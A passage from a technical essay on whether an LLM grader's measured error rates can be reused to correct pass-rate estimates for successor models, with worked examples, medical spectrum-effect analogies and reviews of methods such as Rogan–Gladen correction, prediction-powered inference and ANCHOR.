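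This shows that the formula and its intervals work with real, messy verdicts and a small validation set. It doesn't test plain reuse, because the error rates used to correct GPT-4's win rate came from GPT-4's own comparisons. Those comparisons were split at random, so sensitivity, specificity, the predictive values and the win rate all match across the two parts, apart from sampling noise. The experiment therefore can't provide evidence for one invariance assumption over another. A test of transfer would measure the error rates on Vicuna's comparisons and use them to correct GPT-4's win rate. The six models give thirty such ordered pairs, and the human votes already exist.

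Their experiment on shifting pass rates is the simulation described earlier, in which the grader has the same error rates on both datasets by design, so it doesn't fill the gap. Collot and colleagues' main experiment has the same limitation. They simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three graders and five models, and gave each grader one pair of error rates for all five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the grader that ranked the models best in 75% of scenarios, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy. This result is useful for choosing graders if error rates are stable. Neither paper reports an experiment that measures error rates on one real model and applies them to another, so the case for plain reuse still depends on the argument alone.

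### What happened to the same idea in medicine

This argument has a long history in medicine. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, two early advocates of Bayes' rule in diagnosis, thought that sensitivity and specificity depend on the physiology of the disease and not on the population. If so, a doctor can look up a test's error rates and combine them with the prevalence among local patients to calculate the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. Some teaching material still takes this view. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to treat the two rates as "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes", and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic.

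In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason was that researchers had evaluated them on too narrow a range of patients. If everyone in the diseased group is plainly ill and everyone in the comparison group is plainly well, almost any test looks accurate. In ordinary practice, many patients fall between these extremes, and tests make more mistakes on them.

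This is now known as the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate its practical importance with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when evaluated on infected patients from a hospital clinic and people attending for orthopaedic problems, but a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92% when evaluated in the general population. For a doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, the first pair of figures implies that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second pair 50%.

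Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a systematic check of real tests, which covered 23 meta-analyses with 416 studies in all. Each meta-analysis pooled at least ten studies of a different medical test. The check excluded studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, because the researchers in those studies had set the prevalence themselves. For each test, a statistical model estimated how sensitivity and specificity varied with the prevalence of the disease. Between the lowest and highest prevalence for a given test, the rates changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. The association was statistically significant for 8 of the 23 tests, and for all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common. A CT scan for blood clots in the lung showed some of the largest changes. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, its estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and its estimated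 specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Across a larger collection of 6,909 test-accuracy studies, higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

One reasonable reply is that most of the 23 tests showed no significant association with prevalence, and some hardly varied at all. On average, specificity fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence, with the smaller figure for tests that were already very specific. Prevalence also can't change error rates directly. Some other factor, such as disease severity, has to vary with it, and for some tests there may be no such factor. But a meta-analysis of ten small studies can easily miss a real association, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of stability. These points are a better reason to check each test separately than to assume the next one will be stable.

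Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood glucose exceeds a threshold, and a slightly inaccurate test will mostly misclassify people close to it. The number of people close to the threshold depends on the population.

The same mechanism applies to a grader if the quality of answers is a matter of degree. Suppose each answer has a true quality, people pass it if that quality is above a bar, and the grader measures the quality with some random error. The typical size of the error is the same for every answer and every model, so the error is a property of the grader in the plainest sense. If the quality of the old model's answers follows a bell curve centred on the bar, the model's true pass rate is 0.50. If the grader's typical error is also about half the spread in quality, its sensitivity and specificity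 are both 0.85, and J is 0.70.

If the whole curve moves up until the true pass rate is 0.80, a larger share of the good answers are comfortably above the bar, so sensitivity rises to about 0.91. A larger share of the bad answers are near misses, so specificity falls to about 0.79. The judged pass rate is 0.77, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.89, nine points too high. The correction overstates the successor's improvement even though the human standard and the grader haven't changed and no style bias is involved.

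In that example, quality varies continuously and the grader judges by overall impression. Usher-Smith and colleagues accept that error rates can be independent of the population when disease status is truly binary, though they think the required conditions are rarely met. Whether a number matches a reference solution is closer to a binary question than whether a summary is faithful.

### The price in precision when the assumption holds

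Even if the grader's error rates are exactly the same on the successor, plain reuse can give a very imprecise answer. Lee and colleagues derive the approximate variance of the corrected pass rate:

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² · q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

Here n is the number of successor outputs with verdicts, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the old validation set. The first term comes from sampling the successor's outputs, and a lab can make it negligible by grading more of them. The other two come from the limited number of old labels, so more verdicts don't reduce them. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, because the correction expands the compressed range of judged pass rates back to the full range and expands the noise with it.

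The table below is for a successor with a true pass rate of 0.80, an old validation set of 200 good and 200 bad outputs, and unlimited grader verdicts. The last column gives the number of human labels on the successor's outputs that would achieve the same precision without a grader.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error, in points | Equivalent labels on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
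| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.6 | 245 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 7.7 | 27 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 14.3 | 8 |

Halving J from 0.70 to 0.35 triples the standard error here, because the weaker grader's sensitivity and specificity are also harder to estimate. The lab would need about 3,600 old labels instead of 400 to bring the standard error back to 2.6 points.

The split of the old labels between good and bad outputs also affects the estimate's precision. The sensitivity term is weighted by θ², so as models improve, the precision depends increasingly on how well the lab knows the sensitivity. In the table's first row, that term accounts for 90% of the variance. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between good and bad outputs. Under that rule, the lab would label about 276 good and 124 bad outputs for this successor, which would reduce the standard error from 2.6 to 2.3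 points. But the rule uses the judged pass rate of the model being evaluated, and a lab that reuses old labels chose them before that model existed.

Switching to a more efficient estimator doesn't avoid the division by J. Fiedler considers a tunable form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the old model's true pass rate and adds some multiple λ of the change in the judged rate:

θ̂_new = θ_old + λ(p_new − p_old).

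With labels on the model under evaluation, one can choose λ to minimise the variance, which gives a poor grader little weight. With labels only on the old model, λ must instead undo the grader's compression of real differences, and only λ = 1/J does this. In the running example, this gives 0.50 + (0.76 − 0.55)/0.70 = 0.80, the same as the Rogan–Gladen answer, and Fiedler proves that the two formulas are always identical in this setting. Any method that relies on the old error rates alone must also divide by J.

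Chen and colleagues measured how much precision the Rogan–Gladen correction loses when labels on the evaluated model are available. In simulations where the grader had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference. They also used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, with a random 10% of each set as labels and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader. Their estimates of J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so the lower rows of the table are realistic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method. The tuned method's intervals were roughly as wide as those the forty-odd labels would have given by themselves.

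A defender of plain reuse can fairly object that this comparison gives both methods labels on the model under evaluation, when the purpose of reuse is to avoid needing them. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between the labelled and unlabelled data to future work. For a lab with no labels on the successor, the relevant comparison is in the last column of the table. With a good grader, 400 old labels give the same precision as 245 new ones, a substantial saving if the error rates are stable. With a grader of J = 0.35, the lab could match the precision of the old labels by having people label 27 of the successor's outputs, without assuming anything about the grader.

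## The case for reuse after adjusting for measured features of the outputs

A lab can take a more cautious approach than plain reuse by accepting that a grader's overall error rates can change from one model to the next, but assuming that they change only because the outputs differ in ways it can measure. For example, the successor may write longer answers, use more tables, or get harder questions. If the grader treats long bad answers from both models the same way, the lab can measure error rates separately for long and short answers and correct each group with its own pair of rates.

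Let F stand for the measured features of an output, such as its length, its format, its topic or the difficulty of its task. The assumption is that

P_new(V = 1 | Z = z, F = f) = P_old(V = 1 | Z = z, F = f)

for z = 0 and z = 1, and for every value f that occurs among the successor's outputs. We call this feature-conditional invariance. The successor can have any mix of features and any pass rate for each of them, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same among outputs with the same features. If F records nothing, this is conditional-error invariance again. If F records the whole text, a fixed grader satisfies the assumption automatically, but the lab then has error rates only for answers that the old model wrote word for word. A useful F lies somewhere in between, and the main disagreement about this position is whether a good enough one exists.

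### A grader that is lenient on long outputs

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good outputs whatever their length, but also passes 10% of short bad outputs and 40% of long bad ones. The old model has 400 labelled outputs, 320 short and 80 long, and half of each group are good. Of the 200 bad outputs, 160 are short and 40 are long, so the pooled false-acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

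Of the successor's outputs, 30% are short and 70% are long. 80% of the short outputs and 60% of the long ones are good, so the true pass rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. The grader passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the short outputs and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 of the long ones, so the judged pass rate is 0.712.

With the pooled error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.712 − 0.16) / (0.90 − 0.16) = 0.746. That is almost nine points too high, and worse than no correction at all. The old rate of 0.16 came mostly from short bad outputs, but more than four fifths of the successor's bad outputs are long, and its overall false-acceptance rate is really 0.35. Correcting each length separately gives

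- short outputs: (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80
- long outputs: (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60

and 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.66, which is the true pass rate. The lab needs no new labels for this. It only has to count the successor's short and long outputs and find the judged pass rate in each group.

The stratified estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on the 80 long outputs and the grader's Youden index on long outputs is only 0.5. With unlimited verdicts on the successor, its standard error is 5.9 points, against 2.3 for the pooled estimate. It is still the better choice because the pooled estimate is off by almost nine points. If the grader were only slightly more lenient on long outputs than on others, the pooled estimate would usually be closer. With stratification, the 400 old labels give the same precision as about 64 labels on the successor, and each further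 feature would divide them into smaller groups.

### Stable verdicts or stable labels

Some methods instead assume that an output with given features F and verdict V is equally likely to be good whichever model produced it, so P(Z = 1 | V, F) is the same for both models. This assumption holds the grader's predictive values fixed within each feature group, whereas feature-conditional invariance holds its error rates fixed.

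Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, take this approach. They fit a curve that predicts the label from the grader's score and the response's length, then average the predictions over a new system's responses. They include length because graders often favour long responses. They tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, using GPT-5's ratings in place of human labels. A curve fitted on the base system's responses was right on average for a clone of that system, a "premium" model and a version with a different prompt, but for a system designed to be unhelpful, it overstated the average rating by 0.31.

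Even within a feature group, error rates and predictive values can't both stay fixed when the group's pass rate changes. This may be why the approach failed on a system much worse than the base one. In the length example, the old model's pass rate was 0.50 at both lengths. Reusing its predictive values within each length gives an estimated pass rate of 0.58 for the successor, which is eight points too low.

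Which assumption is more plausible depends on what has changed. If the same model starts receiving more coding questions and fewer history questions, its ability on each topic is unchanged, and the predictive values within each topic should be too. A successor is usually better at the same tasks, which favours assuming that the error rates stay the same. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, states a stricter condition for correcting a grader's scores one by one: the labelled items must come from the same joint distribution of grader scores and reference scores as the items the lab will correct. A new model's outputs would meet that condition only if nothing relevant had changed.

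### Reweighting the old labels

A lab can also adjust for features by giving more weight to the old outputs that resemble the successor's. Prediction-powered inference has a version of this for covariate shift, in which the chance of a given label for a given output stays fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the grader's average overstatement the "rectifier", and under covariate shift they weight each labelled output's contribution to it:

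estimate = p_new − the average of w(X) · (V − Z) over the old labelled outputs,

where w(X) is again the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. As before, the lab must know these ratios, and the old outputs must cover everything the successor writes.

In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) use the probability that an output with given features has a label to estimate the pass rate among labelled outputs, unlabelled outputs, or both. A lab evaluating a successor wants the rate among unlabelled outputs, which the paper's method estimates by weighting each labelled output by the odds that an output with the same features is unlabelled. In the length example, with 400 outputs from each model, a short labelled output gets a weight of 120/320 = 0.375 and a long one 280/80 = 3.5. A tuned coefficient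 then determines how much the estimate relies on the grader's verdicts. In large samples, the result is never less precise than an estimate from the reweighted labels alone.

Zou and colleagues need two conditions. Every kind of output must have some chance of being labelled and some chance of being unlabelled, which they call overlap. And once one knows an output's features, whether it has a label must be unrelated to whether it is good. The second condition is reasonable in one of their examples, where a social media company chooses which comments to label by the number of followers an account has. But in the reuse problem every labelled output comes from the old model, so the condition amounts to saying that the two models are equally good at each length. In the example they aren't, and the reweighted estimates go wrong:

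| Method | What has to be the same at each length | Estimate (truth 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted old labels | Pass rate | 0.50 |
| Reused predictive values | Predictive values | 0.58 |
| Reweighted difference estimator | Gap between verdicts and labels | 0.61 |
| Rogan–Gladen within each length | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.66 |

A lab could instead use the weights to update the grader's error rates, which Zou and colleagues also show how to estimate. That raises the false-acceptance rate from 0.16 to 0.31, and the Rogan–Gladen correction then gives 0.68, which is much closer. Some error remains because the weights match the lengths of all outputs, while the false-acceptance rate depends on the lengths of the bad ones.

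Using the full text instead of a few features would satisfy the second condition if the human standard is a fixed rule, because an output's text then determines its label. But the two models' outputs usually overlap too little for this to avoid the errors above. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the ratio for the whole answer is the product of the ratios for each token. If the successor is 5% more likely than the old model to choose each token of a 500-token answer, the ratio for that answer is 1.05 to the power of 500, or about 40 billion. One such answer in the validation set would far outweigh all the others combined, but the set usually contains none.

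Landesberg and Narayan tried this on their five systems, calculating the ratios from the probabilities that each system assigned to the logged responses. The usual check on ratios used as weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. At first it was below 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Averaging calibrated scores on fresh responses, without weights, ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

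Their explanation is that smoothing evens out the weights but can't supply responses the old system never wrote. To measure this gap, they identified the responses most typical of each new system, enough to cover 90% of what it writes, and calculated what share of the old system's responses fell in that set. The share was 19% to 49% for systems that differed meaningfully from the old one. They recommend at least 70%, which only near-clones reached. The probabilities were also unreliable, since the raw effective sample size for the clone was 26% when it should have been 100%.

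A bad result from reweighting therefore doesn't show that the grader treats the new model differently. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of how well grader calibration transfers between domains, tests the assumptions as separate hypotheses. It explicitly declines to infer that the labelling relationship has changed merely because one set of estimated weights fails.

### Ranking a new model that no person has compared

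The most developed method of this kind is for rankings, where a grader sees two models' answers and picks the better one. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the gap between human and grader judgments as a function of measured features, and tests which features matter, correcting for the number tested. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ANCHOR, which extends the idea to a new model that graders have compared with older ones but that no person has voted on.

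ANCHOR starts with human votes comparing the old models' answers. It gives each model i a score s_i and models the probability that people prefer model i's answer to model j's as σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into a ranking. A model that scores 1 higher than another is expected to win about 73% of their comparisons.

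ANCHOR then keeps those scores fixed and uses each grader's verdicts on the old models to learn how that grader departs from human preferences:

P(grader prefers i to j) = σ[ c · (s_i − s_j) + ψ(x_i) − ψ(x_j) ].

Here x_i describes the features of model i's answer and of the prompt, and ψ(x) measures how much the grader favours answers with those features. The number c measures how strongly the grader responds to a difference in human score. Zhou and colleagues call c the grader's sensitivity, but "responsiveness" is a safer name because c is a different quantity from q1.

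Next, the graders compare the new model's answers with the old models' answers. ANCHOR plugs in the values of c and ψ already estimated, so the only unknown is the new model's score. Suppose a grader has a responsiveness of 0.5, and the new model's longer answers give it an advantage of 0.3 on the scale inside σ. The new model beats an old model with a score of 0 in 69% of the grader's comparisons, which corresponds to 0.8 on that scale. Subtracting the bias leaves 0.5, and dividing by the responsiveness gives a human score of 1.0. People should therefore prefer the new model 73% of the time. Without the adjustment for length, the score would be 1.6 and the predicted win rate 83%.

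A last step corrects for estimation error in c, ψ and the old scores. ANCHOR compares each actual vote or verdict with its predicted probability and adds a weighted sum of the differences to the new model's score. It chooses the weights so that small errors in the earlier steps cancel out. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the statistical model is correct, no other estimator in a broad class is more precise in large samples.

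For the new model's score to be recoverable from these data, they make several assumptions:

- Human votes connect all the old models, directly or through a chain of comparisons.
- Features can't fully account for the differences in human scores. If better models always wrote proportionally longer answers, the data couldn't separate a grader's taste for length from its response to quality.
- The feature combinations in the new model's comparisons also occur in the old ones, and none is vastly more common than before. This is the overlap condition again, applied to a short list of features.
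- Each grader has the same responsiveness and the same bias function for the new model as for the old ones. This plays the role of feature-conditional invariance, with the difference in human scores in place of the label Z.
- A grader's bias in a comparison is the difference between two separate contributions, one from each answer, and depends on nothing outside the measured features.

Zhou and colleagues also show that grader verdicts can never replace human votes entirely. Doubling every human score and halving every grader's responsiveness would leave c · (s_i − s_j) unchanged, along with the probability of every verdict, so only human votes can determine the scale. The variance of the new model's score is therefore roughly A/n_H + B/N_J, where n_H is the number of human votes, N_J is the number of grader verdicts, and A and B are constants. More verdicts shrink only the second term. In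 a simulation with 1,000 human votes, raising the number of verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000 greatly reduced the graders' contribution to the variance but hardly changed the contribution from human votes. The exception is a comparison between two equally good models. Their scores remain equal when the scale changes, so A is zero for the difference between them, and additional verdicts keep improving the estimate.

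### How well ANCHOR works

In simulations with ten old models and three graders, ANCHOR's typical error in the new model's score was 0.095, compared with 0.177 when using 150 human votes on the new model instead of grader verdicts. This difference is a strong argument for reuse, but Zhou and colleagues generated the data from ANCHOR's own equations, so all of its assumptions about the graders held.

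Their test on Chatbot Arena is more informative. They used 211,209 comparisons among 20 models, of which 23,284 were human votes and the rest came from ten language-model graders. The features were 12 numbers summarising each response's embedding, a numerical representation of its text. They treated each model in turn as new, hid its human votes, estimated its score from seven selected graders, and compared the result with a score based on human votes for all 20 models. This tests whether a grader's behaviour carries over from some models to another, which Lee and colleagues' experiment did not do because it split each model's own votes at random.

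ANCHOR's typical error was 0.182, compared with 0.287 for a method that pools human and grader votes as if they were interchangeable. On average, ANCHOR placed models 0.55 ranks from their position in the human ranking, while the next best method placed them 0.85 ranks away. Zhou and colleagues also applied ANCHOR to MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions.

The confidence intervals did less well. They were half as wide as those from the pooling method, but only 14 of the 20 nominal 95% intervals contained the human-based score, compared with an expected 19 or so. Part of the shortfall may arise because the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human-based score, which is itself an estimate. But when Zhou and colleagues used all ten graders, the typical error was similar and even fewer intervals contained the human-based score. One would expect this if the graders had preferences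 that the features missed, since more verdicts would narrow the intervals without moving them towards the right answer.

The test may also be easier than predicting for a real successor. For 18 of the 20 models, the remaining 19 included both stronger and weaker ones. If a successor is better than all its predecessors, the prediction has to be based only on weaker models, whose answers may have less in common with the successor's.

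### Effects outside the measured features

The main objection is that graders may respond to something about the new model's answers that the features don't record, such as a confident tone. Suppose this adds δ inside σ whenever the new model is compared with an old one. Since

c · (s_new − s_j) + δ = c · (s_new + δ/c − s_j),

ANCHOR attributes the whole effect to quality and raises the new model's score by δ/c. With a responsiveness of 0.5, this doubles the error. More verdicts from the same grader can't reveal the mistake, because a better model and a more appealing tone would produce exactly the same verdicts. Using several graders helps if their biases differ, because their estimates of the score will then disagree. If they all favor the same tone, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

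Pass-or-fail grading has the same weakness. Suppose the successor's long bad outputs are a little more persuasive than the old model's, so the grader passes 50% of them, up from 40%. The judged pass rate on long outputs rises from 0.70 to 0.74, and the correction within that group gives an estimated true pass rate of 0.68 when the actual rate is 0.60. The overall estimate becomes 0.72, about six points too high. Fiedler found that a grader's J can differ between two models even within one subject. The correction magnifies this mismatch as it does sampling noise, especially in feature groups where the grader is weak.

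Zhou and colleagues state that they assume no effects outside the measured features, and they ran simulations in which graders had a preference for length that ANCHOR did not measure. The estimated scores stayed mostly in the right order, but the new model's position among the old ones shifted. This can happen because the old models' scores come from human votes while the new model's score comes from graders, so a grader's unmeasured preference affects only the new model's score. They suggest calculating how strong such a preference would have to be to reverse a comparison, and note that human votes on the new model could narrow the range. Collecting those votes is sensible, but it brings back some of the labelling that the method was meant to avoid.

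Adding more features to ANCHOR might help. On the Chatbot Arena data, allowing prompt features to interact with response features left all twenty predicted ranks unchanged. This is mildly reassuring, but the test only used the same information more flexibly, so a preference for something absent from that information could remain.

Measured features of the outputs don't capture some changes between models. In the earlier bell-curve example, error rates moved because more of the successor's bad answers were near misses. Splitting those answers by length would not help if near misses are equally common at every length. Splitting by task difficulty would not help either, because a better model's answers improve on tasks of the same difficulty. ANCHOR handles this somewhat better because it lets a grader's verdicts depend on how far apart two models are in human score, though it summarises each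 model's quality in a single number.

The number of features a lab can usefully add is also limited. The features most likely to capture what is distinctive about a successor's outputs are also those on which they overlap least with the old model's. The successor described earlier, which put every answer in bullet points, is an extreme case because the old model never used them.

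## The case for labelling every successor's outputs

The strictest position is that a lab should collect human labels on every successor's outputs and never assume that the grader's old error rates still apply. Li takes roughly this view in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, advising against using old error rates to correct a successor's pass rate unless someone has checked that they are the same on both models. If the error rates have changed, the correction can add more error than it removes. Only labels on the new model can show whether they have changed, and a lab with those labels can estimate the new pass rate directly.

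### The error in a transported correction

Write a for the false-acceptance rate, 1 − q0, and let Δq1 and Δa be the changes in sensitivity and false acceptance from the old model to the successor. The successor's judged pass rate is then

p_new = (q1 + Δq1) · θ_new + (a + Δa) · (1 − θ_new).

The old error rates would predict q1 · θ_new + a · (1 − θ_new). Subtracting the prediction leaves

E = Δq1 · θ_new + Δa · (1 − θ_new).

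We can call E the excess passes, since it is the share of the successor's outputs that the grader passes beyond what the old error rates predict. It is negative if the grader has become harsher. The transported correction subtracts a from the judged pass rate and divides by the old Youden index. Since p_new − a = J · θ_new + E, the result is

estimate = θ_new + E/J.

The error is therefore E/J, which Li and Fiedler both derive in their own notation. Dividing by J makes the error 43% larger than the excess passes, E, when J = 0.70, and nearly three times as large when J = 0.35.

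Suppose the successor's wrong answers are more fluent than the old model's, and the running example's grader now accepts 40% of them, up from 20%, while still passing 90% of good outputs. If the successor's true pass rate is 0.55, the judged pass rate is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.675, which is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 higher than it would be under the old error rates. Correcting with those old rates gives (0.675 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.679, which is 12.9 points too high. With 400 old labels and unlimited verdicts, the nominal 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.73 and excludes the true rate. Collecting more old labels would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

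The formula weights the change in sensitivity by the share of good outputs, so a small change in sensitivity matters when the successor is strong. At a true pass rate of 0.80, a five-point rise in sensitivity produces as many excess passes (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04) as a doubling of false acceptance from 0.20 to 0.40 (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). A lab that worries only about accepting bad outputs could miss the effect of sensitivity.

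A stable Youden index (J) doesn't rule out a large error. If the grader becomes five percentage points more lenient on both good and bad outputs, J stays at 0.70, but the measured pass rate rises by five points whatever the true rate is, and correcting it with the old error rates gives a result about seven points too high. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models as a warning sign, and says a difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

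### When correcting makes a comparison worse

Labs often care less about the successor's pass rate than about how much it has improved. If the error rates are stable, the judged gain is J times the true gain. With excess passes it becomes

Δp = J · Δθ + E,

so the error in the uncorrected comparison is

E − (1 − J) · Δθ.

If the lab knows the old model's true pass rate from its labels, the error in the corrected comparison is still E/J. The correction removes the compression of real differences, (1 − J) · Δθ, but enlarges E. Li points out that when two versions are close in quality, there is little compression to remove, so enlarging E matters more.

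The table below applies this to two successors. The old model's true pass rate was 0.50, sensitivity is 0.90 throughout, and gains are in percentage points.

| Successor's true pass rate | False acceptance on the successor | True gain | Uncorrected gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
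| 0.80 | 0.25 | 30.0 | 22.0 | 31.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 35.7 |

In the last row the successor's judged pass rate is 0.80, which happens to be exactly right. The grader fails 8% of all outputs although they are good and passes another 8% although they are bad, so the mistakes cancel. The correction moves a correct figure to 0.857. (The uncorrected gain is still five points too small, because the grader overrated the old model by five points.)

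Comparing the two error formulas shows when the correction backfires. For a successor that is truly better, it makes the comparison worse if the excess passes exceed

J(1 − J) / (1 + J) × the true gain.

With J = 0.70, this is about 12% of the gain. For the successor at 0.55, 0.6 points of excess passes are enough to make the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one, and a rise in the grader's false acceptance from 0.20 to 0.214 would produce them. For the successor at 0.80, false acceptance could rise to about 0.385 before that happened. The threshold never exceeds about 17% of the gain, whatever the grader's J, because a very good grader leaves little compression to correct and correcting for a very poor one greatly enlarges E.

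If the grader has become harsher on the successor, the excess passes are negative and add to the compression, so the uncorrected comparison becomes less accurate too. Correcting is then worse than not correcting only if E is larger in size than J · Δθ, and in that case the grader already ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Li ran simulations that fit this pattern, with six agents of increasing ability attempting the same 250 tasks. Correcting the comparisons between neighbouring agents multiplied their average error by 1.57 when false acceptance rose with ability, and by 1.01 when it fell. Even when the grader's error rates were the same for every agent, correction multiplied the average error by 1.10, because dividing by J also enlarges sampling noise. So a lab comparing two close models can make the comparison less accurate by correcting it, even if the invariance assumption is true.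 Correction increased the average error much more for successive versions of real coding agents, from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Li also shows that a comparison can go wrong even when the grader treats the two models identically on every task. The difference between the models comes only from tasks that one solves and the other fails, and the grader may be less accurate on some of those tasks than on others. Suppose that out of 400 tasks, the successor solves 60 that the old model failed and fails 40 that the old model solved. The true gain is 20 tasks, or five points. If the newly solved tasks are hard to grade, with a J of 0.4, and the newly failed ones have a J of 0.7, the judged gain averages 60 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.7 = −4 tasks, a loss of one point. Dividing by an overall J of 0.70 makes it a loss of 1.4 points. This could realistically happen if the successor's advantage lies in difficult tasks.

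### Simulations with weaker and less stable graders

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models, A and B, where B was truly five points better. Fiedler kept the grader's sensitivity equal to its specificity, and varied its Youden index and how much that index differed between the models. The simulations mainly compared a Rogan–Gladen correction that applied one set of error rates to both models with methods that used labels from each model.

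One set of simulations made the grader progressively worse while keeping its J five points higher on model B than on model A. The shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often even when the grader was moderately good, and they missed it more often as J fell. The other set fixed J at 0.3 on model A and raised it on model B. The uncorrected comparison was biased even when J was equal on both models, as expected with such a weak grader. The shared correction's bias grew with the gap in J. By the time J reached 0.6 on model B, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

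These conditions are fairly mild because sensitivity and specificity both improve on model B. The grader passes more good outputs but fewer bad ones, so the two effects on E partly cancel. They would not cancel if the grader became more lenient, because it would then pass more of both. In a test on real models answering biology questions, the shared correction made a true lead of about five points look like a 33-point deficit.

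Estimating error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias in the simulations, but the Rogan–Gladen estimates were often too noisy to be competitive. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference did best. With labels from each model, its intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time in the simulations that varied the grader's quality, and it stayed comparatively stable as the gap between the models grew. This is more direct support for labelling the successor's outputs than the bias formula provides, because it shows that a usable alternative exists even with a poor grader.

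### How many labels a grader can save

Labelling every successor would be less of a burden if the grader could do most of the work and a lab needed only a few new labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much it can help. They consider a lab with some labels on the model under evaluation and as many verdicts as it wants. They ask how precise an estimate can be if it has to be unbiased whatever the grader's error rates are. The best possible method multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

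1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = J² · θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels, and J, θ and p all describe the model under evaluation. Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when verdicts are unlimited, so another formula of the same kind can't improve on it.

Their main theorem shows that if a grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most two. A lab that would need 400 labels without the grader still needs at least 200 with it.

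Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and the grader disagrees with people on at least 10% of its outputs. A grader that passed everything would be wrong only on the failures, so it would agree with people at least as often. The most useful grader within this limit catches every bad output and makes all its mistakes by failing good ones. For this model, it would multiply the effective number of human labels by 1.8. The multiplier approaches two only as the model's pass rate approaches 100%.

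Successors are the likely case because the models improve while the grader stays the same. In the running example, with its original error rates, the grader's agreement with people is 0.80 + 0.10θ. It rises only from 0.85 to 0.89 as the model's true pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and above a pass rate of about 0.89 the theorem applies. The multiplier shrinks well before that, from 1.98 at a pass rate of 0.50 to 1.75 at 0.80 and 1.45 at 0.90. (The lab does need fewer labels in absolute terms for a given precision, because a pass rate near 1 varies less from sample to sample.)

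Dorner and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which progress undermines a grader. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, and is right on 80% of them. A newer model gets all of those right and some others too. The grader marks the model's extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and marks the model's remaining errors right because they match. A model with a true score of 85% therefore gets a judged score of 95%, and a model with a true score of 95% gets 85%. From the first model to the second, the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.94 to 0.84, even though its own answers haven't changed. In this situation, adding the grader's verdicts to a set of true labels never helps more than having 1.125 times as many true labels.

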